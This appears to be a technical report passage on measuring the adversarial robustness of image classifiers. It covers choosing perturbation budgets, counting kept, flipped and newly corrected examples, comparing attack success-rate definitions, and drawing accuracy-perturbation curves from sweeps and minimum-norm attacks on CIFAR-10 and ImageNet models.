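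The classifier has to give the grey picture some label, say "cat". The attack can replace any test image with the grey one, so the classifier is wrong about every image that does not show a cat. CIFAR-10's test set has equal numbers of images from ten classes, so robust accuracy is at most 10%. With classes of unequal size, it is at most the share of the largest class.

A classifier that ignores the image and always answers "cat" reaches 10% accuracy at every ε. Any other classifier will probably do worse at ε = 0.5. To classify all the cat images correctly under attack, it would have to answer "cat" for every picture within 0.5 of any of them, which includes a huge variety of pictures besides the grey one.

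At ε = 1 in the ℓ∞ norm, an attack can turn any image into any other, so accuracy is zero unless the classifier gives every possible image the same label. An attack limited to whole pixel levels needs ε = 128/255 to turn any image into a uniform grey, since 255 is odd. The grey image is at most 0.5√d away in ℓ2 and 0.5d away in ℓ1, where d is the number of values in the image. For CIFAR-10 these distances are 27.7 and 1,536, far above the reference budgets of 0.5 and 12.

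These limits apply to robust accuracy. Accuracy measured with a weak attack can still be 60% at ε = 0.5, in which case the evaluator knows the attack has failed.

### Are the reference budgets too large?

Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* that an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 is unrealistically large, because a simple detector can recognise the attacked images. The detector uses a Fourier transform to measure the strength of each spatial frequency in an image. A random forest (a set of decision trees that vote) then uses these strengths to tell attacked images from clean ones.

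They define an attack success rate under detection, which counts only attacked images that fool the classifier and also get past the detector:

success under detection = success rate × share of attacked images the detector misses.

Both rates are fractions of all test images, unlike the attack success rate used elsewhere in this report. The table gives the results for AutoAttack on an undefended CIFAR-10 network.

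| ε | Success rate | Success under detection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5/255 | 23.1% | 9.6% |
| 1/255 | 56.4% | 14.9% |
| 2/255 | 94.4% | 9.8% |
| 4/255 | 100% | 0.3% |
| 8/255 | 100% | 0.0% |

The attack's overall success rate is highest at ε = 1/255. A larger ε fools the classifier more often, but the detector catches so many more images that the overall rate falls. Two minimum-norm attacks, DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack, fooled the classifier every time and got past the detector on 53% and 43% of images, respectively.

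The second part of the objection concerns image size. Lorenz's team repeated the test on ImageNet photographs shrunk to 32, 64 and 128 pixels a side. At 8/255, AutoAttack's success rate under detection fell from 11.0% to 4.3% to 0.7% as the images grew, while DeepFool's stayed near 50%. AutoAttack also needed less perturbation on larger images. At 0.5/255, its success rate ignoring detection rose from 92.8% at the smallest size to 100% at the largest. Results from small CIFAR-10 images may therefore be a poor guide to the budgets that matter for full-size photographs.

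Lorenz and colleagues add that other attacks beat AutoAttack even at its best ε, but their figures only partly support this. On the 64-pixel images, AutoAttack at 1/255 had 54.6% success under detection, compared with 48.3% for DeepFool. The results for their second detector, which examines the network's internal activations instead of the image, better support the claim. AutoAttack's best result against it at that size was 24.3%, and DeepFool's was 52.7%.

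There are good replies to the detectability argument. A budget of 8/255 also allows every smaller perturbation, so robust accuracy at 8/255 already reflects the subtle ones that DeepFool finds. AutoAttack's images are conspicuous partly because its fixed-budget attacks keep using the budget after the label has changed. Although some images in the ball are easy to detect, other misclassified ones may not be.

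AutoAttack also did not target the detector. Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying an attacker who does not know about the defence. If the detector is part of the system, a proper test attacks it together with the classifier, which would probably raise success under detection. The measure also ignores false alarms. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10 the detector missed no attacks, but its F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms, was 96.3%. If the test used equal numbers of clean and attacked images, the detector flagged about 8% of the clean ones.

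According to Carlini and colleagues, a norm bound is useful because it gives robustness a precise definition that one could in principle compute. It was never meant to describe a real attacker. Croce and colleagues call robustness to small ℓp perturbations necessary but not sufficient. On this view, 8/255 is a standard test, like a fixed load in materials testing, and it needs to be hard enough to separate good models from better ones. At 0.5/255, a strong adversarially trained model would lose hardly any accuracy.

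This answers the objection to 8/255 as a benchmark, but Lorenz's team is right that testing an undefended model at that budget reveals little, because its accuracy has already reached zero. A grid that starts well below 8/255 shows how accuracy falls before that point.

### Two example grids

The following grids are for an ℓ∞ attack on CIFAR-10, with every value in levels:

- **Undefended model:** 0, 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1.5, 2, 4, 8.
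- **Adversarially trained model:** 0, 1, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 16, 24, 32, 64, 128.

Both start at 0, which gives the clean accuracy, and both include the reference budget of 8. For the undefended model, 8 is also the end point. In Lorenz's experiment, the attack always succeeded from 4 levels upwards, and most of the change happened between 0.5 and 2. Risse and colleagues found much the same with a small network trained in the standard way, whose adversarial accuracy was 40% at 1 level, 1% at 4 and 0% at 8. An evaluator who tested only 0, 4 and 8 would get the clean accuracy and two values close to zero, but would not see how accuracy falls between 0 and 4.

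The values below 1 require an attack on real-valued pixels, so for 8-bit files the grid has to start with 0, 1 and 2. An undefended ImageNet model may need even finer steps. The best attack of Brendel and colleagues already cut an ordinary ResNet-50 to 37% accuracy at ε = 0.0006, or 0.15 levels, so a grid for such a model could start with 0.02, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.15.

The adversarially trained model needs most of its points at or above the reference budget. Two of the CIFAR-10 models that Scionis and colleagues tested still had 67.8% adversarial accuracy at 8 levels, the only budget the benchmark measures, so most of their curve lies beyond it. The accuracy of older or smaller models falls sooner. The four robustly trained networks in Risse's comparison had between 8% and 27% accuracy at 8 levels. For those networks, an evaluator could drop some of the points above 16 and add more below 8.

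The grid includes 6, 10 and 12 because many models are trained at 8. Risse and colleagues saw the curves of two models bend near the training budget, which was 0.1 on both MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. They suggest that training may have pushed the decision boundary just beyond that budget, which improves the score there without making the model much more robust in general. A grid can reveal such a bend only if it has points on both sides of the training budget. If a defence is claimed to be robust at some other budget, the grid should include that budget and points on either side of it.

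Values of ε above 32 levels are useful only for checking the attack. At 34 levels, if not sooner, no classifier can be right about every CIFAR-10 image, and by 51 most images are unrecognisable. At 128, every image can be turned into the same grey picture, which limits accuracy to 10%, and a working attack should reduce the accuracy of any classifier that responds to its input to about zero. If accuracy stops falling at exactly 10%, the evaluator can check whether the model now gives every image the same label, and add a point at 255.

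Each norm needs its own grid, because the reference budgets differ in difficulty. Scionis and colleagues ran AutoAttack on an ImageNet model trained for ℓ∞ robustness. Its accuracy was 29.5% at the ℓ∞ reference budget, but only 1.4% at the ℓ2 budget of 3.0 and 1.7% at the ℓ1 budget. An ℓ2 grid for this model should therefore have nearly all its points below 3.0, even though the model is adversarially trained.

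An evaluator can also base the grid on the model being tested. Scionis and colleagues did this to trace AutoAttack's curve. They first used minimum-norm attacks to estimate the smallest successful perturbation for each image, then ran AutoAttack at nine percentiles of these distances and at the reference budget. If the percentiles are the 10th, 20th and so on up to the 90th, about a tenth of the images become misclassified between one point and the next, so the measured curve has no long flat stretches. However, each model gets a different grid, so comparing two models requires estimating values between the measured points. Running both models on the combined grid avoids this but takes more computation.

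Comparing attacks rather than models requires only one well-chosen ε per model. Brendel's team set ε so that the best attack would leave roughly 50% accuracy. When accuracy is close to its clean value, no attack achieves much, and when it is close to zero, all of them succeed, so in both cases better and worse attacks give similar results. The chosen values ranged from 0.0006 for the undefended ResNet-50 to 0.33 for Mądry's MNIST model. At 0.33, the MNIST model's accuracy was 60.1% under standard PGD and 49.1% under the team's own attack. On Mądry's CIFAR-10 model, at 0.03, the two attacks differed by only 0.1 percentage points.

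## Counting which examples stay the same, flip or become correct

For every ε on the grid, an evaluator has two predicted labels per test image, one from before the attack and one from after it. Most reports reduce these to two accuracies. The difference between them is a net figure, so if one image goes from right to wrong and another from wrong to right, accuracy stays the same.

### The two-by-two table

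Let N be the number of test images, and sort them by whether the classifier is right before and after the attack:

| | Correct after | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct before** | K (kept correct) | F (flipped) |
| **Wrong before** | G (newly correct) | W (wrong both times) |

The unchanged examples are K + W, although an image in W may move from one wrong label to another. Clean accuracy comes from the top row and adversarial accuracy from the left column:

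clean accuracy = (K + F)/N

adversarial accuracy = (K + G)/N

Since K appears in both, subtracting one from the other gives

drop in accuracy = (F − G)/N.

Suppose a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 images right. An attack flips 300 of them to wrong and corrects 20 of the other 100, so K = 600, F = 300, G = 20 and W = 80. Although 30% of all images flipped, accuracy falls by only 28 points, from 90% to 62%, because the 20 corrected images offset some of the flips. The attack success rate is 300/900, or 33.3%, because only the 900 images that were right before the attack could flip.

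The accuracies before and after the perturbation do not determine F, the number of images that flip from correct to wrong, because G, the number that become correct, is also unknown. If 100 of 1,000 images are wrong at the start and accuracy drops by 28 points, G could be anything from 0 to 100, so F could be anything from 280 to 380. The width of this range equals the clean error, which is 1 percentage point for a model with 99% clean accuracy and 15 for an adversarially trained one with 85%.

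### Attack success rate and its denominators

The same counts yield several rates, and papers call more than one of them the "success rate". The table below is for a case where 30 of the 80 images in W change from one wrong label to another. The last column gives each rate for an attack that leaves every image unchanged.

| Measure | Formula | Invented case | No perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped, out of initially correct images | F/(K + F) | 33.3% | 0% |
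| Flipped, out of all images | F/N | 30.0% | 0% |
| Wrong after the attack, out of all images | (F + W)/N | 38.0% | 10.0% |
| Label changed, out of all images | (F + G + 30)/N | 35.0% | 0% |

In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019) tested 15 attacks on 16 models and divided the number of flipped images by the number initially classified correctly. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues use the same denominator. In *SOUNDBREAK*, Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) also use it when they attack the soundtracks of videos and count how many of a model's correct answers become wrong.

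Malekzadeh Goradel's team defines success rate together with both accuracies. They attack only the initially correct images and count the rest as errors, which gives a simple identity:

adversarial accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate).

The right-hand side is (K + F)/N × K/(K + F), which equals K/N. At a 90% success rate, for example, adversarial accuracy is a tenth of clean accuracy.

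The identity can fail under Dong's definitions because their accuracy formula applies the attack to every test image, including those the classifier already gets wrong. The attack can make some of these correct, so the right-hand side needs an extra term, G/N, the fraction of test images that become correct. In the invented case, 0.9 × 2/3 gives 60%, and the 20 newly correct images raise the adversarial accuracy to 62%.

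Other papers count every wrong answer after the attack as a success. *Attacking Adversarial Attacks as A Defense* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2021) reports a 41.85% success rate for DeepFool, a minimum-norm attack, on a CIFAR-10 model that Zhang's team trained with TRADES. This is 100% minus the model's 58.15% accuracy under attack. The model's clean accuracy was 84.92%, so it got 15.08% of the images wrong without any attack. If none of those images became correct under attack, they make up more than a third of DeepFool's successes. In that case, DeepFool flipped 26.77% of all images, or 31.5% of those the model initially classified correctly.

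This measure is inflated more when the model is less accurate on clean examples. The CIFAR-10 defences in Dong's benchmark had clean accuracies from 66.3% to 94.1%, so an attack that changed nothing would score 33.7% against the least accurate defence and 5.9% against the most accurate.

Counting any change of label has a practical advantage, since it doesn't require the true labels. Its disadvantage is that an attack gets credit for correcting a mistake. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues distinguish three definitions of an adversarial example:

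- **Prediction change:** the classifier gives the perturbed image a different label from the original.
- **Corrupted instance:** the classifier's label for the perturbed image differs from the original image's true label.
- **Error region:** the classifier's label for the perturbed image differs from the perturbed image's own true label.

They consider the three nearly equivalent when perturbations are small and the classifier is highly accurate. If no perturbation changes an image's true label, the last two are the same. Prediction change can still differ from them by several points, because an image misclassified both before and after the perturbation counts as a corrupted instance even if the predicted label stays the same. For the TRADES model, such images could account for a difference of up to 15 points.

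Targeted attacks need a separate success rate, and readers cannot work out accuracy from it. Dong's team picks a random wrong class for each image and computes the share of all images that the model assigns to that class after the attack. An attack can score 0% and still reduce accuracy to zero, by pushing every image into a wrong class other than its target. An attack that changes nothing can also score above zero, because the model already misclassifies some images as their target class. For the CIFAR-10 model with 66.3% clean accuracy, about one in nine errors would match a random target, a success rate of roughly 4%.

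### Real counts from a CIFAR-10 model

Most papers publish only percentages, but Wu and colleagues give the counts for one attack on the TRADES model. The model classified 8,492 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and the team attacked those images with PGD. Their standard settings were an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and 20 steps of 4/255 from a random start. The attack flipped 2,908 images, and the model still classified the other 5,584 correctly.

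- Clean accuracy is 8,492/10,000 = 84.92%.
- Adversarial accuracy is 5,584/10,000 = 55.84%, with the 1,508 initially wrong images counted as errors.
- The drop is 2,908/10,000 = 29.08 points.
- The attack success rate is 2,908/8,492 = 34.2%.

If every wrong answer after the attack counted as a success, the rate would be 44.16%, ten points higher for the same run.

The paper's main results list this model's accuracy under PGD as 55.83%, averaged over three runs. This is within one image of the accuracy calculated from the counts. Either the main evaluation also left out the images the model had misclassified before the attack, or PGD caused the model to classify hardly any of them correctly.

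The count of 2,908 flipped images is also a minimum. The same model's accuracy under AutoAttack was 53.09%, so at least 275 of the images that withstood PGD had a misclassified version within the budget. AutoAttack raises the success rate to 37.5%.

### Natural error and boundary error

These counts correspond to a formula that Zhang and colleagues used to design TRADES. They split the robust error, which is 1 minus robust accuracy, into two parts:

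robust error = natural error + boundary error.

The natural error is the share of images the classifier gets wrong without an attack. The boundary error is the share of images that it gets right but that lie within ε of the decision boundary, the surface where the label changes. Zhang's team states this for two classes. With more classes, the relevant boundary is between the true class and all the others.

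The split is exact because any image the classifier misclassifies before perturbation always counts as a robust error. If the classifier gets the original image right but the ball around it contains a misclassified version, the decision boundary must pass through the ball.

The TRADES model has a natural error of 15.08%. The flipped images show that its boundary error is at least 29.08%, so its robust error is at least 44.16%. AutoAttack raises the lower bound on the boundary error to 31.83%.

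Newly correct images do not appear in the formula. In the invented case, the natural error is 10% and the boundary error is at least 30%, so robust accuracy is at most 60%. The adversarial accuracy of 62% is also an upper bound, but a looser one, because it counts as correct 20 images that the classifier gets wrong without an attack.

Zhang and colleagues use a small example to show how differently the two kinds of error can combine. Points lie evenly on a line from 0 to 1, and their true class alternates between negative and positive every ε. A classifier that follows this pattern exactly has no natural error, but every point is within ε of a boundary, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always answers "positive" has no boundary, so its natural and robust errors are both 50%. With 1,000 points, a perfect attack would flip all of the first classifier's predictions and none of the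 second's, 500 of which are wrong before the attack.

The TRADES training loss has two terms. One rewards correct answers on clean images, and the other penalises differences between the model's outputs on a clean image and on a perturbed version of it. The second term does not use the true label, so it also encourages the model to keep its answer on images it gets wrong. TRADES should therefore make newly correct examples rarer, as well as flipped ones.

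### Skipping or attacking the images that start wrong

An evaluator can count the initially wrong images as errors without attacking them, or attack every image. If K of the N images stay correct, the first method gives an adversarial accuracy of K/N. Initially wrong images can become correct only if they are attacked, so the second method gives (K + G)/N, where G is the number that become correct.

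AutoAttack computes clean accuracy first and attacks only the images that the model classified correctly. In its log for a CIFAR-10 model with 9,327 correct images, for example, the first attack processes 37 batches of 256, while the full test set would take 40. Once one of AutoAttack's four attacks succeeds on an image, the remaining attacks skip it.

*Adversarial Example Generation* (Inkawhich, 2018), a widely used introduction to FGSM, also skips images that the model already misclassifies. It is a tutorial for PyTorch, a library for building neural networks. Its main loop, quoted in a post in the PyTorch forum thread *Adversarial example generation*, checks the model's first prediction for each image. If the prediction is wrong, the loop moves on to the next image without computing a gradient.

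The basic PGD algorithm has no such check. As Wu and colleagues describe it, the algorithm takes an image and a label, and perturbs the image whether or not the model classified it correctly. Attack functions in general-purpose libraries tend to work the same way, so whether misclassified images are attacked depends on the evaluator's own code. Someone who passes the whole test set to the function and then computes accuracy on the output has attacked every image, perhaps without meaning to.

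Minimum-norm attacks should give the same result under both conventions, because an already misclassified image needs no perturbation and is left unchanged. For these attacks, Dong and colleagues also return the original image whenever the perturbation found exceeds ε.

An evaluator can also skip the initially wrong images and leave them out of the denominator, which gives K/(K + F), or 1 minus the attack success rate. The accuracy under attack in the invented case could then be reported as 60% with the wrong images counted as errors, 62% with every image attacked, or 66.7% with the wrong images left out. Two models with identical counts could therefore seem to differ by almost seven points if they were evaluated under different conventions.

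Skipping images the classifier already gets wrong saves computation and gives the tighter bound on robust accuracy. Attacking every image takes more computation but also measures G, which can reveal a fault in the attack. An evaluator who attacks every image and records each result can report K/N as the bound and G separately.

### How an attack corrects a mistake

An untargeted attack normally tries to raise the loss on the true label. If the image is already wrong, this should push it further into the wrong region. A large step can overshoot, however. Take an image with one pixel x, and a classifier that answers correctly when the score

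s(x) = (x − 0.3)(x − 0.5)

is above zero. The classifier is then wrong between 0.3 and 0.5. An image at x = 0.45 has a score of −0.0075 and starts out wrong. The score rises with x at that point, so FGSM lowers x to reduce the score. With ε = 0.2 it lands at 0.25, where the score is +0.0125 and the classifier is right. PGD with steps of 0.05, starting from the image itself, moves to 0.40, where the score is lowest, and stays there. Single-step attacks with a large ε are therefore the likeliest to correct images by overshooting.

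Some attacks push an image away from the label the model predicted rather than the true label. Evaluators may use them because they lack true labels or want to avoid label leaking, in which a model learns to infer the true label from the perturbation. If the model misclassified the original image, such an attack pushes the image away from a wrong label, and the next label it reaches may be the correct one.

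With only two classes, a wrong prediction that changes must become correct. The linear classifier from the first section got images A, B and C right and image D wrong, with scores of 1.0, 0.3, 1.0 and −0.3. If an attack with ε = 0.1 pushes each image away from its predicted label, the first three scores fall to 0.5, −0.2 and 0.55, and D's score rises by 5ε, to 0.2. Image B flips and image D becomes correct, so accuracy stays at 3 of 4 even though half the predicted labels changed. The attack success rate is one in three, and robust accuracy is 2 of 4.

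Transferred perturbations can also correct mistakes. In a transfer attack, which Dong's team includes in its benchmark, the attacker computes the perturbation on a substitute model and applies it to the model under test. Suppose the substitute correctly labels a picture "cat" and the tested model labels it "dog". The attack moves the picture away from the substitute's "cat" class, but it doesn't constrain the tested model's answer. If the picture lies near the tested model's boundary between the two classes, the perturbation may well push it to the correct side.

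The same can happen when the attacker adds a single perturbation to every input, as Hussain and colleagues do with soundtracks. Their success rate counts only answers that were correct at the start, so answers that the perturbation corrects do not affect it.

### Attacking the flipped images a second time

Correction was common in an experiment by Wu and colleagues. They attacked the perturbed versions of the 8,492 images again, this time pushing each one away from the label the model now gave it. That label was wrong for the 2,908 flipped images and right for the other 5,584.

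| | Correct after second attack | Wrong after second attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct after first attack** | 3,033 | 2,551 | 5,584 |
| **Wrong after first attack** | 1,928 | 980 | 2,908 |
| **Total** | 4,961 | 3,531 | 8,492 |

Of the 2,908 flipped images, 2,889 changed label again, 1,928 of them to the correct label and 961 to a different wrong one. The second attack changed 5,440 labels in total, but accuracy on the 8,492 images fell from 65.8% to 58.4%, a net loss of 623 images, so someone who saw only the two accuracies might think the attack was weak.

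The second attack changed 99.3% of the wrong answers but only 45.7% of the right ones. Wu's team attributes this to adversarial training, which stabilises the model's output for the true class. The scores of the other classes change more steeply as the image changes, so they are easier to lower. Part of the effect may also arise because the flipped images were still close to the region of their true class. Each had started there and moved at most eight levels per pixel value.

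The second attack starts from perturbed images, so its results can lie outside the original ε-ball. The counts therefore provide no further information about robust accuracy at 8/255.

Wu and colleagues also found that random noise can undo some flips. They attacked an undefended CIFAR-10 network, then added random noise of up to 8/255 to the attacked images. Accuracy rose from 0.04% to 84.37% under FAB, a minimum-norm attack, but stayed at 0% under PGD. FAB's images lie just past the decision boundary, while PGD's lie further in. The pattern was weaker for the TRADES model, whose accuracy with noise rose from 53.56% to 69.33% under FAB and from 55.83% to 56.03% under PGD. The four counts therefore depend on the exact image the model classifies, so an evaluator should take the "after" label from the attacked image once any later processing has been applied.

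The team built a defence on this fragility. It perturbs every incoming image in the direction that raises the losses of all the classes together. The wrong class's loss usually rises more than the true class's, so many flipped images return to their correct label. As above, the team judged the defence by subtracting the number of predictions it makes wrong from the number it corrects. On the TRADES model, the defence raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 53.09% to 61.28% and lowered clean accuracy from 84.92% to 83.99%.

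These attacks targeted the undefended model, so the gain is not evidence of higher robust accuracy. Wu's team also tested another model with an attack that accounted for the defence, though with an approximate gradient. It reduced the defended model's accuracy only from 66.38% to 65.78%, but a stronger attack of this kind could reduce it further.

### Hypocritical examples

An attack can also aim solely to make misclassified examples correct. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *With False Friends Like These, Who Can Notice Mistakes?*, use the term hypocritical example for a misclassified image that someone has perturbed, within ε, so that the classifier gets it right. They worry about a "false friend" who secretly alters the test data to make a bad model pass its final check before deployment. People inspecting the data might catch wrong labels but would probably not notice small changes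 to the pixels.

The method is PGD, except that each step lowers the loss on the true label instead of raising it. The budget was again 8/255 in ℓ∞. Tao's team tested this on several kinds of poor model. Some were untrained, and others were trained on images of pure noise, on randomly assigned labels, or on images that an attacker had altered to ruin the training. For comparison, they also trained models on clean data.

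A ResNet-18 network trained on clean CIFAR-10 data went from 94.4% accuracy on clean images to 100% on the altered ones. The same network trained on random labels went from 9.8%, about the rate for guessing, to 100%. If deployment required 99.9% accuracy, both would fail on clean images but pass on the altered ones. The table gives results for other networks and datasets, with accuracy under an ordinary attack at the same budget for comparison.

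| Network | Dataset | Training | Clean | Adversarial | Hypocritical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet | CIFAR-10 | Clean data | 95.41% | 0.00% | 100.00% |
| WideResNet | CIFAR-10 | Random labels | 10.21% | 0.00% | 100.00% |
| WideResNet | CIFAR-10 | Noise images | 11.35% | 0.02% | 98.42% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | None | 9.76% | 0.45% | 57.25% |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100 | Clean data | 76.64% | 0.01% | 99.96% |
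| ResNet-18 | Tiny ImageNet | Clean data | 64.03% | 0.02% | 100.00% |

For the networks trained on clean data, a perturbation of 8/255 can move accuracy almost anywhere between 0% and 100%, depending on its direction. Nearly every image these networks misclassify has a correctly classified version nearby, so if an ordinary attack produces few newly correct examples, that is because it pushes images towards misclassification.

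Tao and colleagues define the hypocritical risk as the share of images that have a correctly classified version within ε. When computed only over misclassified images, it is the largest fraction of mistakes that perturbations within ε could correct. It is the counterpart of the robust error, which they call adversarial risk.

Adversarial training reduces the hypocritical risk, but Tao's team found that it remained considerable even with a training method designed to reduce it. On adversarially trained models, they succeeded much more often at correcting misclassified images than at pushing correctly classified ones into a chosen wrong class. This is probably because the true class is often the model's second choice when it makes a mistake, so its region is close to the image, while the region of a chosen wrong class may be far away.

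An evaluator who receives a test set from someone else can guard against hypocritical examples by comparing the images with independently obtained originals. The evaluator cannot detect the tampering from accuracy on the supplied set, because a good model would also score well on it.

### A reporting table

A complete report gives the four counts for each ε, with the norm, the pixel scale and the attack. Readers can then compute the clean and adversarial accuracy, the drop between them and whichever success rate they prefer. If the evaluator skipped the initially wrong images, the entry for newly correct examples should be "skipped", because a zero would suggest that the attack was run on those images and corrected none.

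The evaluator should also keep the result for each image, because accuracy under several attacks combined can't be calculated from each attack's total. Wu's team trained a CIFAR-10 model with Mądry's method and ran nine attacks on it, the most effective of which left 46.97% accuracy. When the team counted an image as misclassified if any of the nine attacks succeeded, accuracy fell to 38.81%, so the model classified about 800 images correctly under the most effective attack but not under another. Paired tests between two models also need the result for each image.

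The table below applies this format to the cases in this section. The counts for the hypocritical attack come from rounded percentages.

| Case | Kept correct | Flipped | Newly correct | Wrong both times | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented case | 600 | 300 | 20 | 80 | 90.0% | 62.0% | 33.3% |
| Linear classifier, pushed away from predicted label, ε = 0.1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 75.0% | 75.0% | 33.3% |
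| TRADES model, PGD, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 5,584 | 2,908 | skipped | 1,508 | 84.92% | 55.84% | 34.2% |
| TRADES model, second attack on the perturbed images | 3,033 | 2,551 | 1,928 | 980 | 65.8% (before second attack) | 58.4% | 45.7% |
| ResNet-18, hypocritical attack, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 9,440 | 0 | 560 | 0 | 94.4% | 100.0% | 0.0% |

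## Running a sweep and drawing the curve

The four counts describe an attack at a single budget, but drawing the accuracy-perturbation curve requires them at many. An evaluator can run a fixed-budget attack at every ε on the grid, search for each image's smallest ε at which that attack succeeds, or use a minimum-norm attack to look for the smallest perturbation directly.

### A sweep with a fixed-budget attack

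The plainest sweep repeats PGD at each budget:

1. Classify every unmodified image and store the predicted label. The share of correct labels is the curve's value at ε = 0.
2. Take the next ε from the grid, in increasing order.
3. Set the step size α in proportion to ε, and keep the number of steps the same.
4. Attack each image, starting from the original.
5. Measure the largest change in each returned image on the raw pixel scale. If any change exceeds ε, stop and correct the code.
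6. Classify the returned images and store a row for each one, with the image's number, its true label, ε, the new label and the measured size of the perturbation.
7. Go back to step 2 until the grid is finished, then compute the four counts at each ε.

Step 3 is easy to forget. Suppose the evaluator keeps α at 2 levels and runs 20 steps at every budget. No pixel can move more than 40 levels from its starting value, so at ε = 64 the attack may never reach the edge of the ball. At ε = 1, a single step is as wide as the whole ball, and each pixel soon only jumps between its two extreme values.

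In their white-box tests, Dong and colleagues set the step size α to 0.15ε and ran 20 steps at every budget ε, which lets each pixel travel up to 3ε in total. By Carlini and colleagues' rule of thumb, the number of steps an attack needs is generally proportional to the budget and inversely proportional to the step size, so scaling α with ε keeps that number about the same. Twenty steps is fairly few, though. At a budget of 8/255 with a step size of 1, Carlini's team expects white-box attacks to converge in under 100 or 1,000 steps.

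### Carrying successes forward

The ε-balls around an image are nested, since a perturbation of at most 2 levels is also one of at most 4. If an attack fools the classifier at ε = 2, the classifier can also be fooled at ε = 4, even if the attack fails when run at the larger size. An evaluator can account for this by counting an image as wrong at ε whenever any run has found a perturbation of size ε or less that leaves it misclassified. An image that starts out misclassified meets this condition at size zero, so it counts as wrong at every ε, even if a perturbation makes the classifier label it correctly.

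The resulting curve never rises as ε grows, and it is at least as close to robust accuracy as the raw curve because it uses more of the attack results. The measured sizes from step 6 can bring it slightly closer. For example, if the attack at ε = 8 returns a misclassified image only 5.3 levels from the original, the image also counts as misclassified at ε = 6.

However, carrying successes forward can hide a faulty attack. Take an invented case in which the attack gets worse as the budget grows:

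| ε (levels) | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw accuracy | 90% | 60% | 50% | 65% | 70% |
| Accuracy with successes carried forward | 90% | 60% | 49% | 48% | 48% |

The raw row shows accuracy rising by 20 points between ε = 4 and ε = 16, although the attacker had more freedom at 16. According to Carlini and colleagues, an attack is probably flawed if its success rate falls as the budget grows. A reader who saw only the last row might mistakenly conclude that half the images withstand very large perturbations. The evaluator should report the carried-forward curve as the estimate and keep the raw curve as a check on the attack.

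### Searching for each image's threshold

A grid gives the accuracy only at the ε values tested. Carlini et al. and Dong et al. suggest a binary search on ε for each image instead. Suppose the attack fools the classifier on an image at any budget of 5 levels or more, and the evaluator searches between 0 and 32. The search tries 16, 8, 4, 6, 5, 4.5 and 4.75. The attack succeeds at 16, 8, 6 and 5 and fails at the other three, so after seven runs the threshold must lie between 4.75 and 5. The evaluator should record 5, because the attack produced a misclassified image at that budget.

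Binary search can also save work on a fixed grid. The grid suggested earlier for adversarially trained models has 12 budgets above zero. Finding the smallest budget at which the attack succeeds takes at most four attack runs per image, compared with 12 for the full sweep.

Binary search only works if an attack that succeeds at one budget also succeeds at every larger one, which is true of a perfect attack but not of every real one. Take the one-pixel classifier from the previous section, which is correct when (x − 0.3)(x − 0.5) is above zero, and an image at x = 0.55. FGSM lowers x by ε. It succeeds for ε from 0.05 to 0.25, which puts x between 0.5 and 0.3, where the classifier is wrong. At ε = 0.3 it overshoots to x = 0.25, where the classifier is right again. A binary search between 0 and 0.6 tries 0.3 first, fails, and then tries only larger budgets, where FGSM always fails. The image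 would seem to withstand any perturbation in that range, although a change of 0.05 is enough to make the classifier wrong.

This is probably why Dong and colleagues ran a line search before the binary search when they used FGSM. The line search raises ε in small steps until the attack first succeeds, and the binary search then covers only the gap between that budget and the one before. With steps of 0.1, it would find a success at 0.1 and narrow the threshold down to 0.05. For the basic iterative method, Dong's team used binary search alone, which is more reasonable because small steps seldom overshoot. But an iterative attack sometimes fails by chance at a larger budget after succeeding at a smaller one, and binary search produces no raw curve that would show this. Running the full grid on a hundred or so images takes little compute and would check for such failures.

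### The whole curve from one distance per image

A minimum-norm attack does the search inside a single run. Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack, as Dong and colleagues write it, minimises

‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · max(Z_y(x′) − max_{i≠y} Z_i(x′), 0),

where Z_y is the logit of the true class and Z_i that of any other class i. The first term is the squared size of the perturbation. The second is positive as long as the true class has the highest logit, and zero once another class catches up. If the constant c is very small, the attack hardly changes the image, and if c is very large, it finds a misclassified image but pays little attention to the distance. The attack therefore uses a binary search to find a suitable c for each image.

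DeepFool, another minimum-norm attack, moves towards an estimate of the decision boundary and stops as soon as the label changes. Scionis and colleagues adapted a version of PGD into a minimum-norm attack by changing the budget during the run. They estimate a starting budget by treating the classifier as linear near the image, so the estimate would be exact for the linear classifier in the first section. After a success, the attack shrinks the budget towards the smallest successful perturbation so far, and after a failure it expands the budget.

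Let dᵢ be the size of the smallest perturbation that the attack found for image i, with dᵢ = 0 if the classifier gets the unmodified image wrong. The whole curve then follows from these N numbers:

ρ(ε) = (number of images with dᵢ > ε) / N.

For example, ten images might have distances of 0, 0.5, 1, 2, 3, 5, 7, 9, 12 and 20 levels. The classifier gets the first image wrong even without a perturbation.

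| ε (levels) | Images with distance above ε | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 90% |
| 2 | 6 | 60% |
| 4 | 5 | 50% |
| 8 | 3 | 30% |
| 16 | 1 | 10% |

The full curve is a staircase that falls by ten percentage points at each distance and reaches zero at 20 levels. A sweep over the five budgets in the table gives five points on this curve. Accuracy is 50% at 4 levels and 30% at 8, but the sweep doesn't show where it falls between them, so a straight line joining those two points is a guess. The horizontal axis should state the norm and the pixel scale. A linear axis is usually better than a logarithmic one, which cannot show ε = 0.

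The image with a distance of exactly 2 counts as misclassified at ε = 2, because the budget allows changes of up to and including ε. Dong's team describes counting the perturbations smaller than ε, which would give 70% at that point if taken literally. The difference hardly matters with real-valued pixels, but it can shift the curve by a full level with 8-bit images, where every ℓ∞ distance is a whole number of levels.

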